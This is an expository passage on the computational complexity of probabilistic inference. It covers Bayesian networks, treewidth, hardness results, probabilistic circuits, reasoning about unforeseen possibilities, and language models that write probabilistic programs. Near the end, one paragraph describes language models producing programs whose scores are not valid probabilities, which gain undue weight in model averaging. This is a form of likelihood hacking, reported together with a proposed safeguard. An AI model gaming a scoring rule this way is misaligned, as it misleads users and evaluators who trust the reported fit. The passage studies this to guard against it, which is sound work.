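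The program can also work backwards from later days to earlier ones. If it rained on day 3, the program deletes the dry row for that day and eliminates day 2. That leaves 0.275 for rain on day 1 and 0.15 for a dry day 1, which rescale to 0.65 and 0.35.

The largest table the program builds on the chain covers two days and has four entries, but a bad elimination order can make the tables much larger. For example, a disease might have ten findings that are independent given the disease, and the program might need the probability of the tenth. If it eliminates the disease first, it multiplies eleven tables into one with 2,048 entries. If it eliminates the other nine findings first, no table has more than four entries. Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give one for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Programs instead use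 rules of thumb, such as eliminating next whichever variable creates the smallest table.

### A loop

A storm has probability 0.1. The power fails with probability 0.4 in a storm and 0.02 otherwise, and the road floods with probability 0.3 in a storm and 0.01 otherwise. A shop closes with probability 0.99 if both happen, 0.9 if only the power fails, 0.5 if only the road floods, and 0.05 if neither happens. Two paths lead from the storm to the shop, one through the power and one through the road, so the arrows form a loop if their directions are ignored.

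To find the probability that the shop closes, the program starts with the storm. Three tables contain it, and their product covers storm, power and road, which makes eight entries. Adding over the storm leaves four:

| | Road floods | Road stays clear |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails | 0.01218 | 0.04582 |
| Power stays on | 0.02682 | 0.91518 |

Multiplying by the shop's probabilities and adding gives 0.112. The largest table again has eight entries, because it covers the power, the road and the shop.

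On the chain, the program had to pass on only one day's probabilities at a time. Here it cannot pass on the separate probabilities of a power cut (0.058) and a flood (0.039), because their product is 0.0023, but the true probability of both is 0.0122. It has to keep the two variables in one table until it has dealt with the shop. In a longer loop, it has to include one extra variable in each table around the loop, which doubles the table's size.

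### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how many variables the program has to keep together. To find it, we draw the network without arrowheads and add a line between any two parents of the same child, since the child's table contains them both. For each order of elimination, we count the variables in the largest table the program builds. The treewidth is the smallest such count over all orders, minus one so that a tree has a treewidth of 1.

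| Network of yes/no variables | Numbers in the model | Treewidth | Largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 50 | 99 | 1 | 4 entries |
| Chain of 50 with an arrow from first to last | 101 | 2 | 8 entries |
| 10 × 10 grid | 361 | 10 | 2,048 entries |
| 50 × 50 grid | 9,801 | 50 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ entries |

In the grids, each variable has arrows from its neighbours above and to the left. As the program eliminates variables, it has to keep a table that covers a whole row, because any two variables in the row may depend on each other through those already eliminated. The large grid is specified by only 9,801 numbers, but its largest table would take about 18 petabytes.

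With n variables of k values each and treewidth w, variable elimination takes time roughly proportional to n × kʷ⁺¹. The other standard exact methods also take time exponential in the treewidth. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, note that network builders therefore usually follow a guideline to give each variable few parents. This is necessary for low treewidth, because the treewidth is at least the number of parents of any variable. But it is not sufficient, since the grid has high treewidth even though none of its variables has more than two parents.

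### Logic problems in disguise

A better algorithm might avoid the large tables. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that no algorithm can do so quickly for every network, unless P = NP. The proof turns a logic formula into a network. Take the formula

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d).

We can turn the formula into a network by making each of its four variables a fair coin. Each bracket gets its own variable, whose parents are the bracket's three letters. This variable is true with probability 1 if the bracket holds and 0 if it doesn't. A last variable is true exactly when both brackets are. With more brackets, a chain of such "and" variables, each with two parents, combines them, so no table is large. A formula with 100 letters and 400 brackets becomes a network with about 4,900 numbers.

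The probability that the last variable is true equals the share of truth assignments that satisfy the formula. Here 12 of the 16 do, so the probability is 0.75. Even a program that only checked whether this probability is above zero would decide whether a formula can be satisfied. For formulas like this one, with three letters in each bracket, this is 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

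A program that computes the probability exactly also counts the solutions, because multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ gives their number. Dan Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* shows that inference in Bayesian networks reduces to counting solutions in this way, and that counting is intractable even for very restricted formulas, such as those without "not". Finding one solution to such a formula is trivial, since making every letter true works, but counting all the solutions is as hard as for any formula.

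### Approximate answers

Most users would accept an approximate answer, but the construction above also rules out a fast general method for getting within a factor of two of the true probability. When a formula has no solution, the probability is 0, and the only number within a factor of two of 0 is 0 itself, so such an approximation would reveal whether the formula has a solution.

Without evidence, it is easy to estimate a probability to within 0.05. The program simulates the network from causes to effects about 740 times and reports the fraction of runs in which the event happened. That fraction is within 0.05 of the true probability at least 95 per cent of the time.

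Even estimating a probability to within a fixed absolute error is hard when there is evidence. Leland and Choi (2025) show why with a construction in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*. It adds a fair coin Y to the network for a formula, along with a variable E that is true if Y is heads and the formula holds, or if Y is tails and every letter is true. If the formula has S solutions, the probability of heads given E is S/(S + 1). That is 12/13 for the example formula, at least 1/2 for any formula with a solution, and 0 for a formula without one. An estimate with an error below 1/4 is therefore enough to tell whether a solution exists. Requiring ten more coins to land heads in the second case raises the 1/2 to 0.999, so even an error of 0.49 would be small enough. Poole and Mackworth's textbook gives the general result in *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*,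 that estimating a conditional probability with an absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard.

Simulation fails here because the program has to throw away every run in which E is false. With 100 letters and a single solution, E is true in about one run in 10³⁰.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is hard. In their 1997 paper, *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, they add that this result concerns networks whose tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The "and" variables above have such tables. According to *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, by Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, the 1997 paper showed that efficient approximation is possible when every probability stays above a fixed bound. For example, if no table entry is below 0.1, a single observed fact has a probability of at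 least 0.1, so at least a tenth of the simulated runs are kept. Ten observed facts can still have a joint probability of only 10⁻¹⁰. Abdelbar and his colleagues also prove that, even with the bound, finding the most probable combination of values is NP-hard, and so is approximating it.

Other ways of relaxing the question have been less successful. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that several looser guarantees used in place of exact counting do not make the problem easier in the worst case. A program could also sample from the conditional distribution without computing any probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that, under reasonable assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from even though nobody can compute their probabilities efficiently.

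All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method with guarantees for every network, but a particular network may still be easy.

### Does the treewidth have to be small?

Small treewidth is enough to make inference fast. In 2010, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag asked whether it is also necessary. Their answer assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that, for some constant c greater than 1, solving 3-SAT with n letters takes time at least proportional to cⁿ. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which requires only that the time grow faster than any polynomial.

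Kwisthout and colleagues start from a 2007 theorem by Dániel Marx about constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for variables so that every listed pair of variables has an allowed combination. In their example, four variables can each take three values, and four constraints leave 3 of the 81 combinations. They turn such a problem into a network much as above, with a uniform distribution for each variable and an "and" of all the constraints, so the probability that all the constraints hold in the example is 3/81. A single "and" with all the constraints as parents would create a large treewidth, and an ordinary branching tree of "and" variables could too. To avoid this, they arrange the "and" variables along the structure that variable elimination would follow in the original problem, which raises the treewidth by at most three.

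A fast inference method for networks of large treewidth would therefore also solve constraint problems of large treewidth. They concluded that if ETH holds, no algorithm that accepts every network can run in time

f(G) × s^g(w),

where s is the size of the network's description, w is its treewidth, f is any computable function of the graph G, and g grows more slowly than w / log w. Variable elimination would then be close to the best possible. The theorem left room for faster methods on special classes of network. Kwisthout and Bodlaender (2009), in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference*, also record that the argument needs variables with an unlimited number of values.

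ETH turned out to be false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows, with a proof that a computer has checked, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time for formulas with n letters, m brackets and any fixed number of letters per bracket as

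(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The fraction log log n / √log n approaches 0 as n grows, so the time eventually falls below cⁿ for every c greater than 1. Simpler proofs followed, including an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

By the 2010 theorem, a fast algorithm for arbitrary networks of large treewidth would still refute ETH, but since ETH is false, this is no longer a reason to think that such an algorithm cannot exist. There may still be no such algorithm. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity makes the same point about everything that researchers derived from ETH.

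The NP-hardness of exact and approximate inference never depended on ETH, and neither did the link to counting. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) give a separate argument that treewidth matters in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*. They consider only yes/no variables and ask about the easiest graphs of each treewidth, not the hardest. Suppose inference were always fast on some family of graphs with growing treewidth. A graph with large enough treewidth can be turned into a large grid by deleting and merging variables, and a large enough grid can be turned into any planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) in the same way. Inference on planar graphs is NP-hard, and setting the tables so that merged variables always agree and deleted links have no effect turns a planar problem into one on the supposedly easy graph.

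The argument needs two assumptions. One is that no family of fast algorithms, with a different one for each input size, solves NP-complete problems, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The other was a conjecture about how large the treewidth must be to guarantee a grid of a given size, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy proved in the 2010s. The refutation affects neither assumption, but it undermines the sharper versions of the result, which use ETH to specify how fast the time must grow with treewidth. Under these assumptions, the time must still grow faster than any polynomial in the treewidth.

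*Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) suggests that, if a separate conjecture holds, exact inference needs memory that grows exponentially with treewidth.

The new algorithm also counts solutions, so it applies directly to inference. If every variable in a network has at most two parents and every probability is a multiple of 1/16, four fair coins can decide each variable's value. A formula with five letters per variable then describes the whole network, and counting its solutions gives any probability exactly. For such networks, exact inference no longer has to take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

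This has no practical effect. Even if we ignore the constant hidden in the formula and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 0.97n for a million letters and 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ letters. Including the constants makes this far worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the main algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2 to the power 10¹⁰ letters. A second version, in an appendix, also tries every combination on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters and brackets, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula that long. Later algorithms may have lower thresholds.

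### Probabilistic circuits

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' result applies to methods that must work for any numbers in the tables. Particular numbers can make a network of any treewidth easy to query. In the extreme case, the probabilities in every table are the same whatever values the parents take, so all the variables are independent. Modellers can therefore look for models built to be fast to query, instead of a fast method that works on every model.

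Peharz describes networks and similar models as easy to represent but "hard to run", and proposes probabilistic circuits as a remedy. A probabilistic circuit computes a probability from three kinds of node. A leaf holds a distribution over one variable. A product node multiplies its inputs. A sum node takes a weighted average of its inputs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

The first two columns of the animal table, "bird" and "flies" without "turkey", make a circuit with four leaves. A fifth of the animals are birds, and 90 per cent of those fly. Of the others, 10 per cent fly. The circuit is

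0.2 × A × B + 0.8 × C × D,

where A and C are leaves for "bird", with probabilities 1 and 0, and B and D are leaves for "flies", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. To answer a question, set each leaf to the probability of the value the question specifies. If the question leaves a variable open, set its leaves to 1.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a bird that flies? | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
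| Does it fly? | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Is it a bird? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Is it a flightless animal other than a bird? | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

All four results agree with the joint table. Conditioning takes two passes and a division. For example, the probability that a flying animal is a bird is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. "Bird" and "flies" are independent within each product, but not in the weighted average of the two products.

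Setting a leaf to 1 gives the right answer only under two conditions:

- **Smoothness:** all the inputs of a sum node cover the same variables.
- **Decomposability:** no two inputs of a product node share a variable.

Suppose we want to add up a circuit's output over both values of "flies". At a sum node, the total of a weighted average is the weighted average of the totals, so we can add up each input separately. At a product node, decomposability ensures that only one input contains "flies". The others are constant factors, so we only need to add up that one. Repeating these steps takes us down to the leaves, where the probabilities of flying and not flying add up to 1. The same reasoning holds for any set of variables at once, so one pass through the circuit gives the probability of any partial description, in time proportional to the circuit's size.

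The shortcut fails if a circuit breaks either condition. Multiplying two leaves that are both about flying breaks decomposability. If the leaves give flying probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their product adds up to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 over the two cases, but setting both leaves to 1 gives 1. An equal average of one leaf about flying and another about being a bird breaks smoothness. It adds up to 2 over the four combinations, but the shortcut again gives 1. Smoothness is easy to restore by giving each input of the average a leaf for the variable it lacks, and Peharz calls it a mostly cosmetic property. Decomposability is the condition that limits the form a circuit can take.

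A probabilistic circuit's answers can change as sharply as any other model's. The 100 lamps on one electrical circuit can be modeled as a weighted sum of two products with 100 leaves each. In one product, which has weight 0.99, each lamp is lit with probability 0.98. In the other, which has weight 0.01, every lamp is dark. Setting two lamps to dark, a third to lit and the other 97 leaves in each product to 1 gives 0.000388. Setting the third lamp's leaves to 1 as well gives 0.0104. Dividing the first result by the second gives the 0.04 found earlier, the probability that the third lamp is lit when the other two are dark. The lamps all depend on each other when the state of the power is unknown, yet each evaluation takes only about 200 multiplications.

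The multiplications and additions that variable elimination performs on a network form a circuit, which is small when the treewidth is small. Circuits can also be small for networks of large treewidth, when zeros in the tables or independences that hold only in some contexts make most terms zero or identical.

Some questions, such as which combination of values is most probable, need a further condition. A program can answer this one in a single pass by replacing each sum with a maximum. This gives the correct answer if the circuit is deterministic, meaning that for any complete description at most one input of each sum node is above zero. The animal circuit is deterministic because its "bird" leaves are 1 and 0. The larger of 0.2 × 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72, so the most probable animal is a flightless one that isn't a bird.

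### What circuits give up

A circuit can approximate any distribution, but it may have to be enormous. Peharz notes that some distributions with a compact network have no compact circuit. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result implies that some sums over all combinations of values of a compact model's variables have no small arithmetic circuit that works for every setting of the table entries, even if the circuit is allowed to subtract and doesn't have to be smooth or decomposable.

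An approximate circuit has the same problem. Leland and Choi measure the error by total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event. They prove that for any error below 1/4, it is NP-hard to turn an arbitrary distribution into a model that answers such questions quickly, whether or not the model is a circuit. The proof uses the coin Y again, because if someone could always build such a model for the distribution over a formula's solutions, one quick question about Y would show whether the formula has a solution.

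A small total variation distance also doesn't guarantee accurate answers about rare events. If we move the 0.0095 probability of flightless turkeys in the animal table to the row for flying ones, no event's probability changes by more than 0.0095, but the probability that a turkey flies goes from 0.05 to 1. Leland and Choi prove that a model can be as close as one likes in total variation distance and still misjudge some events by an arbitrarily large factor. These large errors occur on rare facts, which can change a conclusion most.

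Requiring a circuit to be deterministic can make it much larger. Leland and Choi give the example of an n × n grid of yes/no variables, where a combination is possible if an odd number of rows, or an odd number of columns, have a count of yeses divisible by three. A decomposable circuit for a distribution over these combinations needs a size of only about n², but the size of one that is also deterministic must grow exponentially with n, even if an error of nearly 1/16 is allowed. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

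Most large circuits satisfy a stricter form of decomposability, in which a single fixed tree determines how every product divides up the variables. This makes them easier to build and allows further operations, such as multiplying two circuits. But the tree has to suit the data, or the circuit can become much larger. Suppose the data lists ten random yes/no facts and then repeats them. If the tree separates the first ten from the last ten, the circuit has to add 2¹⁰ = 1,024 products, one for each pattern. If it pairs each fact with its copy, two products per pair are enough, or 20 in all.

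In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on artificial sequences, some repeating items from nearby positions and others from distant ones. They trained circuits that differed only in which positions the tree paired. The figures show the average loss in predicting the next item, where lower is better. They include a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, for comparison.

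| Data | Tree pairs nearby items | Tree pairs distant items | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby repeats | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant repeats | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

The circuit nearly matched the Transformer with the right tree, but its loss doubled with the wrong one. A sum node can combine circuits built on different trees, and Zhao and colleagues prove that some functions have a small circuit that combines different trees but no small circuit that uses only one. On a mixture of the two kinds of sequence, combining trees reduced the loss from 6.219 to 5.431. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the loss was 6.527 either way. They conclude that combining trees does let small circuits represent more functions, but that nobody yet knows how to train such circuits well on realistic data.

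Another limitation they identify is that a circuit predicts the next word as a weighted average of a limited number of fixed distributions, so its prediction can never be more definite than the most definite of them. In English, often only one or two words out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 are plausible next. When the average was replaced with the kind of output that Transformers use, a simple circuit called a hidden Markov model matched a small Transformer on the Penn Treebank, but not on a larger collection of text. But the modified model is no longer made only of sums and products, so setting leaves to 1 no longer gives its marginal probabilities.

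## What happens when the new fact was not in the model?

A probabilistic circuit or a Bayesian network can answer questions only about its own variables. The animal table without "turkey", for example, still gives 0.9 when the witness reports a turkey, because its rows do not distinguish turkeys from other birds.

### Unlisted exceptions

In that table, the 0.1 probability that a bird does not fly covers all the unlisted exceptions, and the 0.9 probability that it does is an average over every kind of bird. That average would be the same if every turkey flew and slightly fewer of the other birds did, so it does not determine the probability for turkeys alone. Once the witness reports a turkey, the modeller has to find that probability elsewhere and build a larger model.

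A missing fact is different from an unlikely one. If the model gives "turkey" a probability of 0.05, the report is surprising, but conditioning still works. Conditioning also fails if that probability is 0, because the formula would divide by zero.

### Laskey's proposal

Laskey observed in 1990 that probabilistic programs, like the early expert systems, worked only on repetitive problems whose form their builders had anticipated. She proposed a program, the Probabilistic Reasoning Environment, that would build its own Bayesian network, detect when the network was failing, and revise it.

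The program would build the network from six-part arguments, following a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In Laskey's example, a robot called Prescilla discovers that her favourite necklace is missing and suspects the maid.

| Part | What it contains | Prescilla's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The starting fact | The necklace is missing |
| Claim | The conclusion | The maid took it |
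| Qualifier | The strength of the link | How much likelier a missing necklace is if the maid took it |
| Warrant | A pointer to the knowledge behind the link | What Prescilla knows about maids who steal |
| Backing | A pointer to a causal explanation | What she knows about theft and missing things |
| Rebuttals | Exceptions worth listing | She misplaced it, or someone else took it |

The grounds, claim and qualifier are enough to build a network. Prescilla argues from an effect to a cause, but the program always draws the arrow from cause to effect, which prevents cycles and usually keeps the tables small.

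The program uses the warrant, backing and rebuttals to look for exceptions. It detects the listed rebuttals immediately. It can find other exceptions by tracing the warrant back to the knowledge it used, and more by searching the backing. It cannot find exceptions that appear nowhere in its knowledge. Laskey accepted that the program would sometimes miss an exception, because listing them all would take too much work.

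### A signal that the model is wrong

In a logical system, a contradiction shows that some assumption is false. A probability model may never produce a contradiction, because improbable things should happen occasionally. A low probability for the data is not a reliable warning either, because any particular long series of observations is improbable. In Laskey's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. The most likely sequence of ten tosses is all heads, but its probability is only 0.35.

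If the program has a second model, it can divide the probability of the data under one model by its probability under the other. For example, a particular sequence of five heads and five tails is about 165 times as probable with a fair coin as with the 0.9 coin. But when something surprising happens, there may be no second model yet, so Laskey suggested dividing the probability of the observed data by the expected probability of data generated by the current model. For ten tosses of the 0.9 coin, this expected probability is (0.9² + 0.1²)¹⁰, or about 0.137.

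| Ten tosses, in a particular order | Probability | Laskey's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| Nine heads and one tail | 0.039 | 0.28 |
| Five heads and five tails | 0.000006 | 0.00004 |

A low ratio signals conflict, and here it identifies the right sequence. The ratio works less well for longer sequences. A sequence of 100 tosses with 90 heads and ten tails is what the model predicts, but its ratio is about 0.000003, because rare sequences with hardly any tails dominate the expected value. Comparing the logarithm of the probability with its expected value avoids this problem, and the difference is zero for this sequence.

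After a conflict, the program would look for the arguments responsible. Laskey's candidates are arguments whose strength, if changed, would greatly reduce the conflict, and arguments with a rebuttal that has become probable. She suggested searching first for exceptions that are likely, that would change the answer most, or that are easy to check.

### The missing necklace

Prescilla rarely misplaces things, so she looks for a thief and remembers that the maid cleaned the house the day before. Her first network has two variables, with an arrow from "the maid took it" to "the necklace is missing". She then adds "the maid is dishonest" as a cause of the theft.

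Invented figures can illustrate how her beliefs might change. Suppose the maid is dishonest with probability 0.1, a dishonest maid takes the necklace with probability 0.2, and an honest one never does. If the maid doesn't take it, it goes missing for some other reason with probability 0.01. Given that the necklace is missing, the probability that the maid took it is 0.02/0.0298, or about 0.67.

A co-worker who employs the same maid now says that she is honest. If the co-worker would say this of 90 per cent of honest maids and 10 per cent of dishonest ones, the probability of theft by the maid falls to 0.20. The remaining 0.80 goes to "some other reason", which the network does not break down. Laskey's ratio falls from 0.032 to 0.015, and Prescilla decides to revise her model.

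Prescilla is still sure that she did not misplace the necklace, but she remembers that the children were playing in the room and adds this as another possible cause. Suppose the children play there one day in twenty, and on those days the necklace goes missing with probability 0.1 even if the maid is innocent. The old probability of 0.01 becomes 0.1 for those days and about 0.005 for the others. The probability that the maid took the necklace falls to about 0.02. Conditioning in the old network could not produce this drop because that network had no variable for the children.

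Laskey called her proposal a "preliminary framework" and reported no implementation or test. She did not say how low the ratio should fall before the program revises its model, or how to turn the strength of a remembered association into a probability, which the program would need for every arrow.

### Making room for a new possibility

Economists and philosophers study exceptions that nobody has thought of under the name "growing awareness". Conditioning removes possibilities, but a reasoner who learns of a new one has to add it and decide what happens to the probabilities of the others. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Karni and Vierø propose that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same.

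One of their examples is Columbus, who could not have listed the discovery of a new continent among the outcomes of his voyage. Suppose he considered three outcomes, and then gave the new one a probability of 0.4:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lost at sea | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Turns back | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Reaches India | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Reaches an unknown continent | not considered | 0.40 |

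Turning back is still 2.5 times as probable as being lost at sea. If Columbus conditions the new distribution on not reaching an unknown continent, he gets the old distribution back, so the rule is Bayesian conditioning in reverse.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They assume that a person maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and that the discovery does not change how she ranks lotteries over outcomes she already knew. They also assume that if two plans differ only in their outcomes under the old possibilities, the discovery does not change which one she prefers. Her preferences between such plans depend on the ratios of the old probabilities, so those ratios must stay the same.

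The rule also covers possibilities that had probability 0. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. Once doctors learn that this can happen, they give it a positive probability and reduce the probabilities of the other possibilities in proportion. *Reverse Bayesianism*, a follow-up note by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2018), extends the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities.

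The rule does not determine how probable the new possibility is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the initial probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a program still needs the number. If someone adds "turkey" to a model of birds, the rule keeps the probability that a bird flies at 0.9, but it does not supply the 0.05 for turkeys. Karni and Vierø (2016) later model people who assign some probability to discovering things they cannot yet describe.

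The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the ratios between existing probabilities may rationally change. Physicists before Einstein could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. Becoming aware of special relativity, in which it does not, changed the relative probability of the two answers.

In another of their examples, someone expects a French or German film at the local cinema, either a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the difficulty of the language will also affect her enjoyment. She knows that the owner is simple-minded, so he probably chose a film with simple language. She associates simple language with thrillers. Suppose the language is simple with probability 0.9, and the probability of a thriller is 0.7 if the language is simple and 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller then rises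 from 0.5 to 0.66, although nobody has told her anything new.

A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, first adding the new possibility without changing the ratios and then learning something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject the second step as artificial because no new evidence arrives. That step seems less artificial for a program, which could add a variable for difficulty and then condition on a stored fact about the owner that its old model could not use.

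Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, under which the old probabilities hold only on the assumption that things are as the person previously supposed. This works for relativity, since a physicist can keep her beliefs conditional on Newton's theory unchanged. It fails for the film, because the new distinction divides every old possibility and excludes none. They conclude that the prospects for a general rule are poor, but they keep a restricted version of the ratio rule as a guide to when beliefs should stay stable.

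### Building a network for each question

In the early 1990s, other researchers made more progress on a narrower problem, in which the general knowledge is available but the particular situation is new. Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992) explain their approach, called knowledge-based model construction, in *From knowledge bases to decision models*. In their example, an airline receives a report of smoke from an engine and must decide whether to replace the engine or repair it on the plane. The probability of a delay depends on the time until departure, the spare parts available, the age of the aircraft and how busy the maintenance crew is. A fixed network would need variables for all such factors and for every aircraft.

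John Breese's program ALTERID instead stored general rules with placeholders. Under one rule, a bearing fault in any DC-10 produces heavy smoke with probability 0.75, moderate smoke with probability 0.20 and none with probability 0.05. Without the fault, the probabilities are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. ALTERID first tried to deduce the answer to a question by logic. If that failed, it found the relevant rules, filled in the particular aircraft and built a network from them. If 2 per cent of the engines have a bearing fault, a report of heavy smoke raises the probability of a fault to about 0.60.

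In the 1990s, Laskey and Suzanne Mahoney developed a related method that grew into multi-entity Bayesian networks. The modeller writes fragments of a network that apply to any entity of a given type when stated conditions hold. The burglar alarm could be a fragment in which the alarm at any house depends on a burglary at that house and an earthquake in its region. This model needs six numbers whether there is one house or a thousand, while an ordinary network for a thousand houses would need 5,001.

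Suppose the owner hears her alarm, which gives a burglary a probability of 0.374, and then learns that an alarm is sounding at a house across the region. The program applies the fragment again to add the second house, and the earthquake is now a possible cause of both alarms. The probability of a burglary at the owner's house falls to about 0.014, and nobody has to supply any new numbers to the model.

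These systems can handle a previously unseen aircraft or house, but they cannot handle a new kind of cause, such as roadworks that shake the houses, until somebody writes a rule or fragment for it.

### Programs written by language models

Language models offer another source of general knowledge, because they have learned from large collections of text. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a small probabilistic program for each question. A probabilistic program is code that includes random choices. Each run produces one possible world, so the program defines a joint distribution without listing the probability of every world.

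Their system uses the language model Llama-3.1-70B and the programming language WebPPL, and works in four steps:

1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code. "Fey and Ollie lost to Lane and Jamie" becomes a condition on a function called "lost", which nobody has defined yet.
2. It writes eight descriptions of what else might matter and how the variables depend on each other, then scores them and keeps the best.
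3. It turns this description into a program that defines all the missing functions.
4. WebPPL runs the program repeatedly, keeps the runs that match the observations, and computes the answers from them.

In one case, an athlete called Kay pulls a shoulder muscle in a tug-of-war match. The language model wrote a program in which each athlete has a 0.05 chance of such an injury in each match, and an injured athlete pulls with 0.7 times their usual strength. These figures are guesses, but they let the program account for the injury when predicting Kay's later matches.

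Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's judgements about short stories of sports tournaments, in three experiments:

| Experiment | What the story explained | People judging | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The variables and how they affect each other | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | The names of the main variables only | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new fact that another participant had written | 20 | 9 |

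People answered eight questions about each story, such as how strong an athlete was and who would win a new match. They gave five guesses per question to show their uncertainty. The team compared these answers with the programs' answers and with those Llama-3.1-70B gave by itself, either directly or after reasoning in words.

The programs' answers generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. They matched people's answers better than the language model alone did, except in the biathlon stories, where the two did about equally well. The gap was largest in experiment 3, which introduced unforeseen facts. The language model alone often changed its answers too much after a surprise. A single loss by a strong athlete could reverse its answer about who was better, despite several earlier wins.

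These results are encouraging for the approach, but the experiments measured how closely the models' judgments matched people's, not how accurate they were. The third experiment also used only nine of the 81 facts that participants had written, all of them single sentences about one athlete, which excluded facts such as rain. Wong and colleagues expect stronger language models to do better both on their own and when writing programs, so the size of the gap between the two may be different with current models.

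The system also had a version of the missing-variable problem. It could not properly represent "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the team gave it an example program that put events in order. It could recombine the ideas in its examples but had difficulty producing new ones.

Writing a separate program for each question also means there is no longer a single joint distribution. Answers from one program are consistent with each other, but a second program might set Kay's strength after the same injury to 0.9 of the usual strength, and nothing ensures that the two programs use the same value.

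### Averaging many programs

Because any one program may be wrong, a language model can write many. In *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025), Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 statistical models from a plain description of each problem. The method averages the models' answers, weighting each answer by the probability its model assigned to the observed data.

In one problem, a user has recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wants a forecast for the next day. In the listed data, 17 of the 21 later days repeat the previous day's weather, though Domke gives 14. Two simple models show the effect of weighting each model by how probable it makes the data. If the days are independent and every rate of rain is equally likely beforehand, the forecast is 0.375. If each day repeats the previous day's weather with some unknown probability, and every value of that probability is equally likely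 beforehand, the forecast is 0.78. The second model makes the observed sequence about 28 times as probable, so the weighted forecast is 0.77, while a plain average gives 0.58. Domke reports a similar difference for his full set of models, with 0.793 for the weighted forecast and 0.573 for the plain average.

Many of the programs did not run. The share that worked was 93.8 per cent for rain, 55.5 per cent for a problem about opinion polls, and about 1 per cent for estimating the density of gold along a rod. In the polling problem, one program received almost all the weight, and the result was not obviously better than a plain average. *RefineStat* (2025) has small language models, with at most 8 billion parameters, rewrite parts of a program when statistical checks show problems. On five datasets, it did about as well as a method that used two copies of the larger model GPT-4.

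Weighting programs by how well they fit the data also rewards programs whose scores are not valid probabilities. Suppose a program gives every day a score of 0.9, whether rainy or dry. The scores for the two outcomes add up to 1.8, so they cannot be probabilities. Yet the program gives the 22 days a score of about 0.1, while the better of the two valid models gives them about 0.000004. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) describes language models producing programs with this kind of flaw and defines a safety condition for programming languages that would rule them out.

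The weights are approximate even for honest programs, because the exact probability of the data is usually too hard to compute. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) argues that the method can give different results when the same model is written in different but equivalent terms.

The weights also add up to 1 even when all the programs are poor. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that the averaging assumes one of the candidates is adequate. It proposes stacking instead, which chooses the weights that make the combined predictions most accurate. Stacking can make better use of several flawed programs, but it can't add a variable for the fact that matters if none of them has one.

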